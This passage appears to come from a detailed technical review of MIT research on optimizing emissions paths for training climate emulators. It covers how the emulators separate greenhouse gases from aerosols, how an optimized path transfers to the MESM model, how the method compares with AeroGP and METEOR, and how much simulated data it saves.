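The sine wave was also more robust to changes in the emulator. Womack tried single layers of 8, 16 and 32 neurons and a network with two layers of 16, without retuning the optimizer. Starting from constant emissions, the optimization failed with 8 neurons and with two layers. In both cases the error did not settle at a low level over 1,000 updates, although it did with the standard network. Starting from the sine wave, all four networks gave similar paths. The two-layer network's error oscillated rapidly around the hundredth update, perhaps because its gradients had become too large, but soon stabilized. Larger networks generally needed more updates.

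Womack and colleagues cite the similar paths as a sign that the optimization finds physically important features rather than quirks of one architecture. But all four paths in their comparison start from the sine wave, whose period hardly changes during optimization, so they will look alike whatever the networks have learned. The constant start would be a harder test of the claim, and two of the four networks failed with it. Better learning rates might have fixed those failures, so they don't refute the claim.

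The choice of moving averages affected the baseline and the optimized emulators differently. The standard inputs use averages over 5, 30 and 100 years.

| Moving averages | Baseline emulator | Optimized from constant emissions | Optimized from the sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1, 5 and 10 years | Less accurate than with medium averages | Fastest improvement and lowest error; beat the baseline | Slow variations added to the path |
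| Medium: 30, 50 and 70 years | Most accurate | Slow at first, but beat the baseline | Large, steady changes throughout |
| Long: 50, 100 and 200 years | Almost as accurate as with medium averages | Slowest improvement | Rapid variations added to the path |

When the optimization started from the sine wave, the error fell at a similar pace with all three sets of averages, though from different initial levels. When it started from constant emissions, the optimized emulator and the baseline did best with different inputs. The size of the optimized emulator's advantage therefore depends on the inputs as well as the training data, and it might differ if each emulator were given its own best inputs rather than the same ones.

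### A checklist for users

1. List the kinds of scenario that the emulator will have to predict, and include several examples of each in the target set.
2. Set aside whole families of scenarios for testing before the optimization starts. Keep an extension in the same group as the scenario it extends.
3. Include abrupt experiments only if the emulator has to handle them, and always combine them with policy scenarios.
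4. Try several starting guesses, including one that oscillates over a century or more.
5. Plot the target error after every update. If it stalls or swings, adjust the learning rates first, then widen the target set.
6. Train the baseline until its error stops falling, on the same measure that will appear in the results.
7. Train new networks from different random weights on the finished path, and report their absolute errors alongside the percentages.

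## Teaching one emulator to separate greenhouse gases from aerosols

An emulator of CO2 alone only has to learn how warming follows from past emissions. When five agents change together, it also has to learn how much each one contributes. Errors in these contributions can go unnoticed because aerosols mask part of the warming from greenhouse gases. *AeroGP* (Dewey, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) puts the cooling from human-made aerosols over the industrial era at about 0.5 °C, with a range of 0.22 to 0.95 °C. An emulator that gets the contributions wrong will misjudge how much of the masked warming appears as countries clean up their air.

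### Why agents that move together are hard to tell apart

In the standard policy scenarios, emissions of the different agents rise and fall together, partly because burning fossil fuels releases several of them at once. Suppose that G is the forcing from greenhouse gases and S is the size of sulfur's opposite forcing, both in watts per square metre. Suppose also that S is always 0.3 of G, and that the true warming in °C is

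T = 0.6G − 0.5S

On any such path, this equals 0.45G. But a model with T = 0.75G − 1.0S also gives 0.45G, so it fits the data equally well. The same is true of every model T = aG − bS in which a = 0.45 + 0.3b. More data with the same ratio would not narrow the choice. The two models disagree only when the ratio changes:

| Situation | G | S | True warming (°C) | Wrong model (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
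| Usual ratio | 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sulfur halved | 4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Sulfur gone | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sulfur only | 0 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Extra sulfur | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The wrong model exaggerates both sulfur's cooling and the greenhouse gases' warming, and the two errors cancel as long as the ratio holds.

Real scenarios don't keep an exact ratio, but small departures from it do little to tell the models apart. If S is 0.1 above its usual share, the two models' predictions differ by 0.05 °C, less than half the year-to-year variation in a full-scale climate model.

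A single path can still separate the two effects if the agents change independently at some point. If G stays at 4 while S rises from 1.2 to 2, the true warming falls from 1.8 to 1.4 °C. Dividing this 0.4 °C fall by the 0.8 increase in S gives sulfur's correct coefficient, 0.5. A real emulator needs many such contrasts because each agent also acts over several timescales.

### Optimizing five emissions paths at once

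In their five-agent experiment, Womack and colleagues trained the baseline emulator on the six Priority 1 scenarios with all agents active. For the optimized emulators, they added two target sets to the four from the CO2 experiments. One follows the Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP), which runs climate models with only some of the agents changing so that researchers can attribute warming to its causes. The other follows the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), which studies deliberate interventions in the climate.

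Optimizing for all sets together reduced the error by a median of 53% over all the scenario sets and 61% on the DECK. These figures involve information leakage because the same scenarios were the optimization targets. The large gain on the DECK probably comes from better separation of the agents' effects. Only CO2 changes in the DECK, and the baseline was never trained on CO2 that rises without the other agents, so it has the same problem as the wrong model does when sulfur is gone.

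Optimizing for the DECK alone raised the error over all sets by 780%, to almost nine times the baseline's. The DECK's two scenarios contain no changes in methane, nitrous oxide, sulfur or black carbon, so they give the optimizer almost no information about how the network should respond to them. Optimizing for the two CS3 scenarios also led to severe overfitting. In general, narrow target sets harmed accuracy more with five agents than with one, which Womack and colleagues attribute to the added difficulty of separating the agents' effects.

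The optimized emissions look quite different from the standard scenarios, but some agents still vary together. In the example that Womack and colleagues show, CO2 and methane follow similar paths with many rapid variations, while sulfur and black carbon follow similar paths that change more slowly. This difference should help the network distinguish greenhouse gases from aerosols, but it helps less in distinguishing methane from CO2 or black carbon from sulfur.

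### What each test isolates

The researchers tested the emulators on scenarios that change the usual mix of agents. The table gives the results for the emulator optimized for all sets.

| Test | What it isolates | Seen during optimization? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMIP, greenhouse gases only | Combined effect of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide | Yes | R² of 0.96 to 1 |
| DAMIP, aerosols only | Combined effect of sulfur and black carbon | Yes | R² of 0.96 to 1 |
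| GeoMIP, sulfur injection | Effect of a large amount of extra sulfur | Yes | R² of 0.96 to 1 |
| Pollution control (AerChemMIP and RAMIP) | Falling aerosols while greenhouse gases stay high | No, though some mixtures combine parts of target scenarios | Accurate |
| CO2 pulses (ZECMIP) | Warming that remains after CO2 emissions stop | No | Final temperature too low |
| Policy scenarios from earlier CMIP phases | No single agent; other combinations of all five | No | Accurate |

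An R² of 0.96 means the typical error is about 20% of the temperature's spread in that scenario, since √(1 − 0.96) = 0.2.

**Greenhouse gases only and aerosols only.** Both DAMIP tests use the Medium scenario. In one, the greenhouse gases follow the scenario while the aerosols stay constant, and the other does the reverse. These tests most directly reveal the kind of error in the example. The baseline did not correctly divide the warming and cooling between the agents, and it systematically overestimated sulfur's cooling.

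The GeoMIP scenario G6sulfur starts from high emissions and injects enough sulfur to lower the temperature to that of the Medium scenario. Womack and colleagues used automatic differentiation to calculate the sulfur emissions needed. The baseline follows the temperature well until the injection begins, then predicts too little warming, as the wrong model does with extra sulfur.

The amounts of sulfur in this test are unrealistically large. The original GeoMIP protocol puts sulfur into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, where particles last much longer than near the ground. The simple climate model treats all sulfur as short-lived particles in the lower atmosphere, so producing the same cooling takes far larger emissions. The researchers therefore regard the scenario as a stress test, not a plausible intervention.

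This test is hard for the baseline because the baseline may have learned the wrong coefficient for sulfur and also has to extrapolate far beyond any sulfur emissions in its training data. The aerosols-only test uses ordinary emissions, so it is better evidence that the baseline has misjudged how much of the climate response comes from greenhouse gases and how much from aerosols.

The Aerosol Chemistry Model Intercomparison Project (AerChemMIP) includes a scenario with strong air-pollution controls but little action on climate change. The Regional Aerosol Model Intercomparison Project (RAMIP) has a similar one, in which greenhouse gases follow a high path and aerosols a much cleaner one. Both correspond to the rows of the example in which sulfur falls while G stays at 4. Only the emulator optimized for all the target sets was accurate on these scenarios. The emulators optimized for only some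 of the sets did badly, and the baseline had some of its worst results here.

These tests are more convincing than the DAMIP and GeoMIP scores because the optimizer never used the scenarios. The scenarios are still not completely unfamiliar, since each agent's emissions mostly stay within the range of the optimized training path and only their combination is new. The highest of the earlier policy scenarios, SSP5-8.5 and RCP8.5, also exceed that range.

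The Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project (ZECMIP) compares climate models' estimates of how much the temperature changes after CO2 emissions stop. In one of its scenarios, emissions follow a bell-shaped path that ends at zero and total 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2. This scenario is a harder test than the others because the emulator has to isolate the effect of CO2, extrapolate to a larger amount and predict a slow response.

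The emulator optimized for all sets did much better than the others, with an R² of 0.73 against −0.59 for the next best. By the same calculation as before, its typical error was about half of the temperature's spread, compared with about 1.3 times the spread for the next best. Womack and colleagues attribute its better performance to the CO2-only scenarios among its targets. An error of half the spread is still substantial, although R² is a strict measure for a temperature that changes little once emissions have stopped.

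The emulator settles at too low a temperature, probably because its longest moving average covers only 100 years. Three centuries after emissions stop, that average has fallen to 5% of its value when they stopped, while the slowest part of the climate model is still adjusting. Womack and colleagues suggest using longer averages and giving the network more information about past emission rates. The error matters for carbon budgets because an emulator that underestimates lasting warming overestimates how much CO2 people can emit within a temperature limit.

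### Where the ability to separate agents comes from

The emulator optimized for Priority 1 made the same kind of mistakes as the baseline. An optimized training path therefore teaches an emulator to separate greenhouse gases from aerosols only if the targets include scenarios in which the two change separately. Otherwise, the optimization does not favor paths with the contrasts needed to tell their effects apart.

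This qualifies the claim in the abstract that the emulator isolates the agents' behaviour "without single-forcing runs", which are simulations in which only one agent, or one group of agents, changes. The method does use such runs, but on the simple climate model, which needs less computing than an ESM. The temperatures from those runs guided every update of the training path. The emulator itself trains on no single-forcing runs, and a modelling centre that used the method would not have to run any on its ESM.

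The comparison also favors the optimized emulator because its training path reflects the DAMIP scenarios and the CO2-only DECK, while the baseline trains only on policy scenarios that mix forcing agents. Training the baseline on the single-agent scenarios as well would show how much of the gain comes from optimization and how much from including those scenarios. That baseline would need more simulations, so the optimized path could still be the better choice for an ESM even if the difference in accuracy shrank.

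The results suggest that the emulator can separate greenhouse gases from aerosols, CO2 from the rest and, in the stress test, the effect of extra sulfur. But none of the tests above changes methane alone or black carbon alone, so they don't show whether the emulator could predict the effect of a policy aimed only at methane.

All of these results come from the simple climate model, which has no random weather to obscure a small aerosol signal and adds up the forcings of the agents. An emulator trained on an ESM would have to handle noise and more complicated interactions, but it could also learn from maps, while the emulator in this experiment had only one global temperature per year. Womack and colleagues expect the maps to make separation easier, since different agents warm or cool different places.

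### Global tests and local policies

Zewe writes that an emulator trained with the new technique can capture the effects of "local pollutant control policies" that cut one pollutant while other emissions keep rising. The AerChemMIP and RAMIP tests do match the description of one pollutant falling while others rise, but "local" is inaccurate because the simple model has no regions. If Europe cut its sulfur emissions by a million tonnes and South Asia increased its own by the same amount, the model would calculate no change.

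The original RAMIP experiments cut aerosols in separate regions, including East Asia, South Asia, and Africa with the Middle East. Womack and colleagues used global averages instead and state that they did not test regional differences. They tested a ratio of greenhouse gases to aerosols that the standard scenarios don't produce.

Zewe adds that the "traditional emulators" in the study failed this test. The term refers to the study's own small baseline network. Other researchers have built emulators specifically to handle aerosols, and the experiment doesn't show how those would have done.

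### Running the ESM separately for each agent

The direct alternative is to run the ESM once for each agent. In the example, a run with only greenhouse gases would give the coefficient 0.6, and a run with only sulfur would give 0.5. This requires no optimization, and the results also help attribute past warming.

The drawback is that five 250-year simulations for each of five agents add up to 6,250 simulated years. An ESM that simulates 10 to 20 years per day would need roughly 10 to 20 months to run them one after another, and a slower one would need several years. Running fewer simulations per agent would save time, but the effect of a single aerosol can be so small that researchers need a large ensemble to detect it.

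AeroGP is a thorough version of this approach. Dewey and colleagues trained it on aerosol experiments with the Norwegian Earth System Model (NorESM). It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones and estimates the uncertainty. Its inputs are yearly emissions of sulfur dioxide, black carbon and organic carbon for six regions and the whole world. Its output is a map of temperature change with grid cells about 2 degrees wide. Unlike the MIT emulator, AeroGP can therefore distinguish an emissions cut in Europe from one in South Asia.

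The emulator's training data come from about 5,800 simulated years, based on the run lengths and ensemble sizes that Dewey and colleagues list and excluding the baseline runs needed for comparison. The five RAMIP experiments, with ten simulations each, account for 2,550 of those years. Most of the data already existed, which made the project practical. The team added only two experiments, in which sulfur dioxide and black carbon move in opposite directions. The pairs in MIT's optimized path seem to lack this kind of contrast.

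Dewey and colleagues also found that the emulator generally improved as they added more diverse data, even though they had to mix two versions of NorESM to get it. This is independent evidence that variety in the training data matters. But AeroGP covers only aerosols, so its users need another emulator for greenhouse gases.

### Getting by with one single-forcing run

Sandstad, Steinert and colleagues (2025), in *METEORv1.0.1*, describe a compromise that needs only simulations modelling centres already run for CMIP. Their emulator, METEOR, predicts maps of yearly temperature and precipitation. They first fit its greenhouse gas response to simulations in which CO2 is abruptly quadrupled. They then use that response to estimate how much of the change in the historical run and one future scenario comes from greenhouse gases, and treat the rest as the effect of sulfur.

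In the example, the CO2 run gives a coefficient of 0.6. The combined data give 0.45G, so sulfur must account for −0.15G. Since S is 0.3G, sulfur's coefficient is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5, which is correct. But the subtraction magnifies errors. If the CO2 run gave 0.63 instead of 0.6, an error of 5%, sulfur's coefficient would be 0.18/0.3, or 0.6, which is 20% too high.

Sandstad and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder also includes effects unrelated to sulfur. They assign black carbon the same geographical pattern as greenhouse gases, although they note that its real pattern is markedly different. Separating the effects further would require step experiments for other agents, which only a limited number of older models have run.

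Another possibility is to build more physics into the emulator. *FaIRGP* (2023) uses Gaussian processes to correct the temperatures predicted by FaIR. The emulator was trained on historical and policy scenarios, then tested on NorESM's response to aerosols alone. It came closer to NorESM than FaIR did, while a Gaussian process without FaIR's physics had difficulty. Dewey and colleagues, however, describe FaIRGP as one of several emulators that did relatively poorly on aerosols because greenhouse gases dominated the training data. Still, FaIRGP was tested against a full-scale model, which the MIT team's five-agent experiment did not use.

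### When the effects don't add up

AeroGP and METEOR both rely on the assumption that the effects of different forcing agents add up. Dewey and colleagues subtract a baseline run to isolate the aerosol response, and Sandstad and colleagues add the greenhouse gas and aerosol responses together. Dewey and colleagues cite evidence that temperature responses tend to be additive, but there are exceptions. *Nonlinear Response of the Surface Energy Balance to Changes in Anthropogenic Aerosols* examines one, the overlapping effects of aerosols and irrigation on temperature in South Asia. According to its abstract, simulations of individual forcings do not account for such interactions.

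Suppose the true warming in the example were 0.6G − 0.5S + 0.05GS. Separate runs would still give 0.6 and 0.5, because the last term is zero whenever one of the agents is absent. With G at 4 and S at 1.2, the separate effects would add up to 1.8 °C, but the true warming would be 2.04 °C. Five agents form ten possible pairs, and five single-forcing runs contain none of them.

An optimized path with all agents active would include these interactions in the training data, which could be an advantage over separate runs. The five-agent experiment could hardly show this advantage, because greenhouse gases and aerosols in the simple climate model affect each other only through temperature, which slightly changes how quickly CO2 and methane leave the air. The optimization therefore did little to favor a path that would reveal stronger interactions in an ESM.

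## Running the optimized scenario on a more complex climate model

An emissions path optimized on the simple climate model is useful in practice only if it also produces good training data in a slower, more realistic model. The modeller runs the slower model on the optimized path and trains a new emulator on the resulting temperatures.

Womack and colleagues tried this with one slower model, MESM, and with CO2 as the only forcing agent. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that a path will transfer from one type of model to another.

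### Why a path might transfer

The two models don't have to predict the same temperatures. They only have to agree roughly on which emissions paths make good training data.

In the one-weight example, the true response was y = u − 0.1u² and the best training value was u = 5.6. Suppose this is the simple model's response and the complex model's is y = u − 0.05u². At u = 6 the complex model gives 4.2 instead of 2.4, but its best training value for the same two targets is still 5.6. If the complex model has a different kind of curve, such as y = u − 0.02u³, its best training value is 5.73, and training at 5.6 makes the squared error only 2% larger than it would be at 5.73.

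The transfer is riskier if the complex model contains something the simple one lacks, such as an additional slow component. Nothing in the optimization would then favor the long stretches of emissions that reveal it. The researchers assume that the emulator's error depends on emissions similarly enough in both models for the simple model's gradients to point in a useful direction.

### The MIT Earth System Model

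MESM's atmosphere has latitude and height but no longitude, so the Sahara and the Caribbean share a single average. Its land model is simplified in the same way. In the ocean component, temperature anomalies (departures from the normal state) spread downwards much as heat spreads through a solid. The component does not calculate how currents respond to warming.

According to *Description and Evaluation of the MIT Earth System Model (MESM)* (2018), modellers can vary MESM's climate sensitivity and rate of ocean heat uptake over wide ranges. The model takes little enough computation that they can run large ensembles, and because it includes atmospheric chemistry, it can use emissions as input.

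MESM's ocean makes it a harder test than another model with three temperature components. When heat spreads by diffusion, reaching ten times the depth takes a hundred times as long. At a mixing rate of 1 square centimetre per second, heat takes about 3 years to reach 100 metres and about 300 years to reach 1,000 metres. MESM therefore has a continuous range of response times, which three components can only approximate. But it is still much simpler than an ESM, in which winds, clouds and ocean currents can shift as the planet warms.

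### Fitting the simple model to MESM

Before optimizing, the researchers recalibrated the simple model in two stages, using scenarios in which only CO2 changes.

1. They prescribed the CO2 concentration in both models, for example with an increase of 1% a year, and adjusted the simple model's temperature constants until its global warming matched MESM's. The carbon cycle plays no part in such runs.
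2. They ran both models from emissions and adjusted the carbon-cycle constants until the CO2 concentrations matched.

As in the original calibration, this separation keeps an error in one part of the model from hiding an error in another.

The researchers ran every MESM scenario 30 times from different starting states and used the average to calibrate the simple model and to train and test the emulators. Averaging 30 runs reduces random variation by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which leaves less noise than in most ESM experiments. If MESM varied from year to year by 0.117 °C, the figure given earlier for other climate models, averaging would reduce that to about 0.02 °C.

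After recalibration, the simple model stayed within about 0.1 °C of MESM on paths where temperature rises steadily and within about 0.2 °C on paths with little warming, but it did much worse on some other paths.

### An emulator with one output per latitude

The emulator takes the same five summaries of past CO2 emissions as before but returns one temperature for each latitude band. If the network keeps its sixteen neurons, each additional band requires only sixteen more weights and a constant. All bands share the same neurons, so each band's temperature is a different combination of the same sixteen signals.

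Bands near the poles cover less area than bands near the equator, so the researchers weight each band's error E by the cosine of its latitude φ:

E_global = Σ cos(φ) E(φ) / Σ cos(φ)

Suppose the NRMSE is 0.04 at the equator, 0.06 at 60° and 0.12 at 80°. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.17, so the global score is 0.054, compared with 0.073 for a plain average. Weighting is the right way to measure the error over the Earth's surface, but the global score can be good even when predictions for the Arctic are poor.

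The restriction to CO2 has a practical cause. Womack and colleagues mention operational constraints on running MESM from emissions.

### The two training paths

The researchers optimized two paths on the recalibrated model, one from constant emissions and one from a sine wave. The targets were all the CO2-only scenario sets together.

| | Constant start | Sinusoidal start |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions (gigatonnes of CO2 a year) | −21 | −46 |
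| Highest emissions (gigatonnes of CO2 a year) | 121 | 146 |
| General character | High emissions and strong warming, without a substantial period of net removal | Oscillations over a century or more, with long periods of falling and net-negative emissions |

The world now emits a little over 40 gigatonnes of CO2 a year, including emissions from deforestation, so the two peaks are about 3 and 3.5 times present emissions. At its lowest point, the sinusoidal path removes more CO2 in a year than the world now emits.

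### Results against the six standard scenarios

The baseline emulator was trained on MESM's simulations of the six Priority 1 scenarios. Compared with this baseline, the emulator trained on the sinusoidal path alone had a 26.8% lower error on Priority 2 and a 5.6% lower error on the DECK. Training on both optimized paths lowered the Priority 2 error by 32.6% from the baseline, so adding the second path removed only about 8% of the error that remained after the first.

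These percentages are not very stable. In an earlier version of the study, Womack and colleagues reported gains of 12.5% on Priority 2 and 15.6% on the DECK for the sinusoidal path, and 37.9% on Priority 2 for the pair. Both versions found gains, but the single-path gain on Priority 2 has since more than doubled and the gain on the DECK has shrunk by almost two-thirds. Given changes this large, the 5.6% gain on the DECK is weak evidence of a real advantage there.

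The baseline remained the most accurate on Priority 1. In the simple-model experiments, by contrast, optimized emulators beat the baseline on its own training scenarios. One likely reason for the difference is that the optimizer could tune its path to one particular training routine on the simple model's output, but could not do so with MESM's output.

The emulator fits Priority 1 less well than the baseline does, so its gain on Priority 2 can hardly come from a closer fit to the standard scenarios. Those six scenarios probably lack something an emulator needs to predict the later centuries. The missing element may be variety, as the researchers argue, or partly length, because only two of the six continue to 2500. Training a baseline on longer versions of the same scenarios would help settle this.

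### How independent the test is

Womack and colleagues describe the MESM experiment as an independent evaluation that prevents information leakage. It is independent in one important respect, since the optimizer used temperatures from the simple model, while the emulators trained on MESM temperatures and had to predict MESM's response.

The scenarios used to score the emulator also shaped its training path, because Priority 2, the DECK and CS3 were all among the optimization targets. The recalibration may have added to this overlap, since the researchers fitted the simple model to MESM runs that included the 1% annual increase, which is part of the DECK. The experiment therefore tests whether an optimized path still works in a different climate model. It is a weaker test of whether the emulator can handle a kind of scenario left out of the optimization. Leaving one family, such as CS3, out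 of the targets before running MESM would have tested both.

### Where the constant start does better, and where it fails

The path from the constant start gave slightly better predictions than the sinusoidal one on several scenarios with positive emissions: Medium, Medium-Low, Low, and the extensions of Medium and Low. It did badly on overshoot scenarios such as Very Low with Limited Overshoot and High Overshoot. It also did worse than the baseline on the DECK, by 28.9% in the earlier version of the study.

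Womack and colleagues attribute the trouble with overshoot to the lack of a long period of net-negative emissions in the training scenario. Cumulative emissions rise while net emissions are positive and fall once they turn negative, so on an overshoot path the same total occurs twice, first with a cool deep ocean and later with a warm one. The network has to use its moving averages to distinguish the two cases, and a training path without a long decline in the cumulative total gives it few examples to learn from.

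The sinusoidal path contains many such declines. The researchers think its slow oscillations also help to estimate the climate's response times, including the delay caused by heat stored in the deep ocean. On the simple model, several starting guesses led to similarly good emulators. With MESM, the starting guess determined whether the emulator could handle overshoot, so a modeller can't rely on the simple model to find out whether the choice matters.

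### When two good paths interfere

On the high-emissions scenario H-ext, the 1% annual increase and the extended Very Low after High Overshoot scenario, pooling the two paths produced a larger improvement than the separate gains from each path added together.

The pooled emulator was less accurate on Current Trends, one of the two CS3 scenarios, than the emulators trained on either path alone. Womack and colleagues suggest that the network averages the feedbacks from a very hot training path and a more moderate one, producing an intermediate climate that isn't physically possible.

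MESM follows the same equations on both paths, so the two sets of training data do not contradict each other. They conflict during training because five summaries of past emissions describe the state of the climate incompletely, and a small network with a limited number of training steps can fit both sets only approximately. The pooled network must have learned a third solution that is worse than both emulators for this scenario, because the average of their predictions can never be further from the truth than the worse of the two. If one emulator is 0.3 °C too warm and the other 0.1 °C too cool, for example, their average is 0.1 °C too warm.

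A modeller could therefore train one emulator on each path and average the emulators' predictions. This would limit the damage but would probably also lose some of the unusually large gains from pooling.

Womack and colleagues propose other remedies:

- **Reweighting.** The optimization could give more weight to the scenarios that suffer.
- **Boosting.** The optimizer could create paths one after another, each designed to teach what the earlier ones left out.
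- **Joint optimization.** It could adjust several paths at the same time, so that they complement each other from the beginning. The researchers expect larger gains from this than from pooling paths optimized separately.
- **Better starting guesses.** A step experiment could reveal the climate's response times, and the optimization could then start from sine waves with matching frequencies.

The last proposal is probably impractical for the slowest component. By the earlier formula for regular swings, a component reaches about 71% of its full response when the period of the swings is 2π times the component's response time. For FaIR's default response times of 0.9, 8 and 355 years, those periods are about 6, 50 and 2,200 years. Modelling centres are unlikely to simulate even one 2,200-year cycle, so they would need a step or a long plateau to reveal the slowest component.

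### Where the simple model departs from MESM

The recalibrated simple model fails most clearly on paths where warming peaks above 5 °C and temperatures then stabilize or decline. On these paths, MESM stays warm while the simple model cools, and the gap between them reaches 2.5 °C. Womack and colleagues say this means a better training path is probably possible.

The mismatch affects the design of the emissions path but does not put wrong temperatures into the training data, because MESM recalculates them all. If the simple model cools too readily after strong warming, the optimizer misjudges what an emulator would learn from a cut in emissions at that point. The path may then include too few years of the slow, persistent warming that an emulator of MESM needs to learn.

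This could also help explain why the constant start performs worse than expected. Its path produces strong warming, where the two models can differ most. The researchers do not make this connection, and the lack of net-negative emissions may be enough to explain the result. Optimizing again with a simple model that matches MESM better after high warming would show how much each cause contributes.

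The same problem could be larger with an ESM. A modelling centre would first have to use existing runs of its own ESM to recalibrate the simple model. The DECK supplies some, but CO2 never declines in its sudden quadrupling or steady increase experiments, so the simple model could match both well and still have an error like the one with MESM.

### Could a full-scale model run these paths?

The sinusoidal path's highest emissions and large removals both have precedents in earlier ESM experiments. SSP5-8.5, from the previous CMIP phase, reaches roughly 130 gigatonnes of CO2 a year late this century, and modelling centres have run it on many ESMs. An experiment called flat10MIP prescribes emissions of about 37 gigatonnes a year and later removals at the same rate. The sinusoidal path goes somewhat beyond both.

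Sudden changes in emissions from one year to the next are unlikely to make the simulation unstable. Each gigatonne of CO2 adds 0.128 ppm to the atmosphere, so a year at 146 gigatonnes adds almost 19 ppm before land and ocean absorb any of it, and a year at −46 gigatonnes removes about 6 ppm. These steps are large compared with today's annual growth, but much smaller than the sudden quadrupling of CO2 in the DECK, which adds 834 ppm at once.

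Long periods of high emissions are a greater concern. At 100 gigatonnes a year for a century, with 60% of the CO2 remaining in the air, the concentration would rise by about 770 ppm from today's level, to slightly above four times the preindustrial level. ESMs can simulate such a climate, but modellers have much less evidence about how forests, soils and the ocean would take up carbon in it. They know even less about how quickly these stores would release carbon if CO2 were removed faster than it is emitted today.

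An ESM would probably produce usable results for the optimized scenario, but they would depend more on that model's assumptions than results from an ordinary scenario do. Anyone using the emulator to predict the real climate needs to know whether its accuracy on moderate scenarios depends on behaviour learned from extreme ones.

The centre would also have to choose inputs that neither MIT model requires. An ESM needs land-use data for every year, and usually a map of where emissions and removals occur. Location matters little for CO2, which mixes through the atmosphere within about a year, but removing it from only a few grid cells could make the local concentration unrealistically low.

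### What nobody has tested

The largest gap is still the lack of a test on a full-scale Earth system model. No such test seems to have appeared by early December 2026, less than a month after publication. Several other parts of the method have also been tested only on the simple model or not at all.

Precipitation depends on temperature, but extra CO2 also reduces it directly, before the planet warms. Suppose global precipitation rises by 2.5% per degree of warming and falls by 0.6% per unit of forcing. If warming always equals half the forcing, the two effects combine to 0.65% per unit, and an emulator can't separate them. An emissions path for training a precipitation emulator would need periods when forcing and temperature move differently, and optimizing only for temperature doesn't directly favor such periods.

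The MESM emulators were trained on averages of 30 simulations. Averaging removes the chance fluctuations that produce heatwaves and cold spells, so an emulator of extremes would need to be trained on the individual simulations and produce a different kind of output.

All the evidence that an optimized path can separate the effects of greenhouse gases from those of aerosols comes from the simple model. The effects of sulfur and black carbon depend on where they are emitted, but the optimization gives only one global amount per year. The modeller would have to decide how much of it to emit over China, India or Europe. If that regional split stayed fixed, the emulator could not learn what happens when emissions move from one region to another.

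The pooled result comes from two separate optimizations. The expectation that joint optimization would do better and avoid interference is plausible but untested.

### What a test on a full-scale model would have to compare

Modelling centres are running the standard scenarios for CMIP7, so much of the baseline data will exist. The additional work is to run one or two optimized paths on the same ESM and choose a fair comparison.

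Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* that deep-learning emulators trained on only a few simulations can overfit unpredictable fluctuations lasting decades. They recommend large ensembles for evaluation. An emulator trained on the average of 30 runs might outperform one trained on the average of five because its training data contained less random variation.

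Noise in the test data also makes the improvement look smaller. Averaging five runs with yearly variation of 0.117 °C leaves about 0.05 °C of noise. On a scenario that peaks at 2 °C, this noise alone contributes an NRMSE of 0.026. A true drop in NRMSE from 0.060 to 0.044 (27%) would then look like a drop from 0.065 to 0.051 (22%). Regional temperatures vary much more than the global average, so the effect would be larger on a map.

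A convincing test would therefore include at least the following:

- emulators trained on the standard scenarios, on one optimized path and on a pair of optimized paths, with equally large ensembles for every scenario
- an emulator trained on an artificial path that nobody optimized, such as a plain sine wave, to separate the effect of optimization from that of variety
- test scenarios outside both the optimization and the training data
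- errors for separate regions and for precipitation, in physical units and in relation to chance fluctuations

High-to-Low, the scenario that the MIT team did not use, is a convenient test if the baseline does not train on it either, because modelling centres will already have run it. But it resembles High Overshoot, which was an optimization target, so the test should also include a scenario with a different shape.

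Womack and colleagues would like a formal intercomparison project for emulator development that goes beyond FastMIP, an existing pilot comparison of emulators that produce maps. Running the same optimized path on several ESMs would show whether one path can work for all of them or each model needs its own.

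## Comparing it with simpler methods and counting the data saved

Zewe writes that the MIT technique uses "only a fraction of the data typically required". That fraction is one-sixth of the scenarios for one optimized path and one-third for two. But the computing a modelling centre needs depends on the number of simulated years, and one long path can have as many years as several short ones.

### Scenarios and simulated years

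Two of the six baseline scenarios, H-ext and VLLO-ext, continue to 2500. If the other four end in 2150, as in the final CMIP7 protocol, and all start in 2025, the six total 2 × 475 + 4 × 125 = 1,450 years. They also need a common historical run of 175 years, from 1850 to 2024.

Womack and colleagues fix the length of an optimized path in advance, but they do not give it in their main text. The plots in Womack's thesis extend slightly past year 600, which would fit a path as long as the period from 1850 to 2500, so the table assumes 650 years per path. Its percentages are relative to the six standard scenarios.

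| Unit | Six standard scenarios | One optimized path | Two optimized paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 6 | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) |
| New simulated years, if the historical run already exists | 1,450 | 650 (45%) | 1,300 (90%) |
| Simulated years including one historical run | 1,625 | 650 (40%) | 1,300 (80%) |
| Years of training data, if every scenario repeats the historical period | 2,500 | 650 (26%) | 1,300 (52%) |

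A single path saves just over half of the simulated years, and a pair saves 10 to 20%. The last row looks better only because it counts the same 175 historical years six times. If the four shorter scenarios ended in 2100, the standard set would need 1,250 new years, 50 fewer than the pair.

The saving is much smaller compared with older training sets, which usually stop in 2100. ClimateBench, a standard dataset for testing emulators, has six training experiments from the previous CMIP phase. Together they cover 753 years, according to Lütjens and colleagues, so one optimized path would be only 14% shorter.

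The optimized path saves processor time, but it shortens the wait only for a centre that has to run its scenarios one after another. The years of one path have to run in order, so at 10 to 20 simulated years per day, the optimized path's 650 years take 33 to 65 days. A centre with enough processors to run the standard scenarios side by side can finish them about as quickly, since the historical run followed by an extension to 2500 is also about 650 years.

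Centres that take part in CMIP7 will run the standard scenarios anyway, because policy and impact research needs them. For these centres, an optimized path would add 650 years of simulation, and the reason to run it would be a more accurate emulator. The data saving matters to a centre that runs simulations only to train an emulator, for example after updating its climate model.

Such a centre would also need data to fit the simple climate model to its own model. An experiment that quadruples CO2 and one that raises it by 1% a year, each run for 150 years (the standard length in the previous phase), would add 300 years and bring the total for one path to 950. Most centres run both experiments for every new model version, so these years often require no extra simulation.

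### Ensemble members and money

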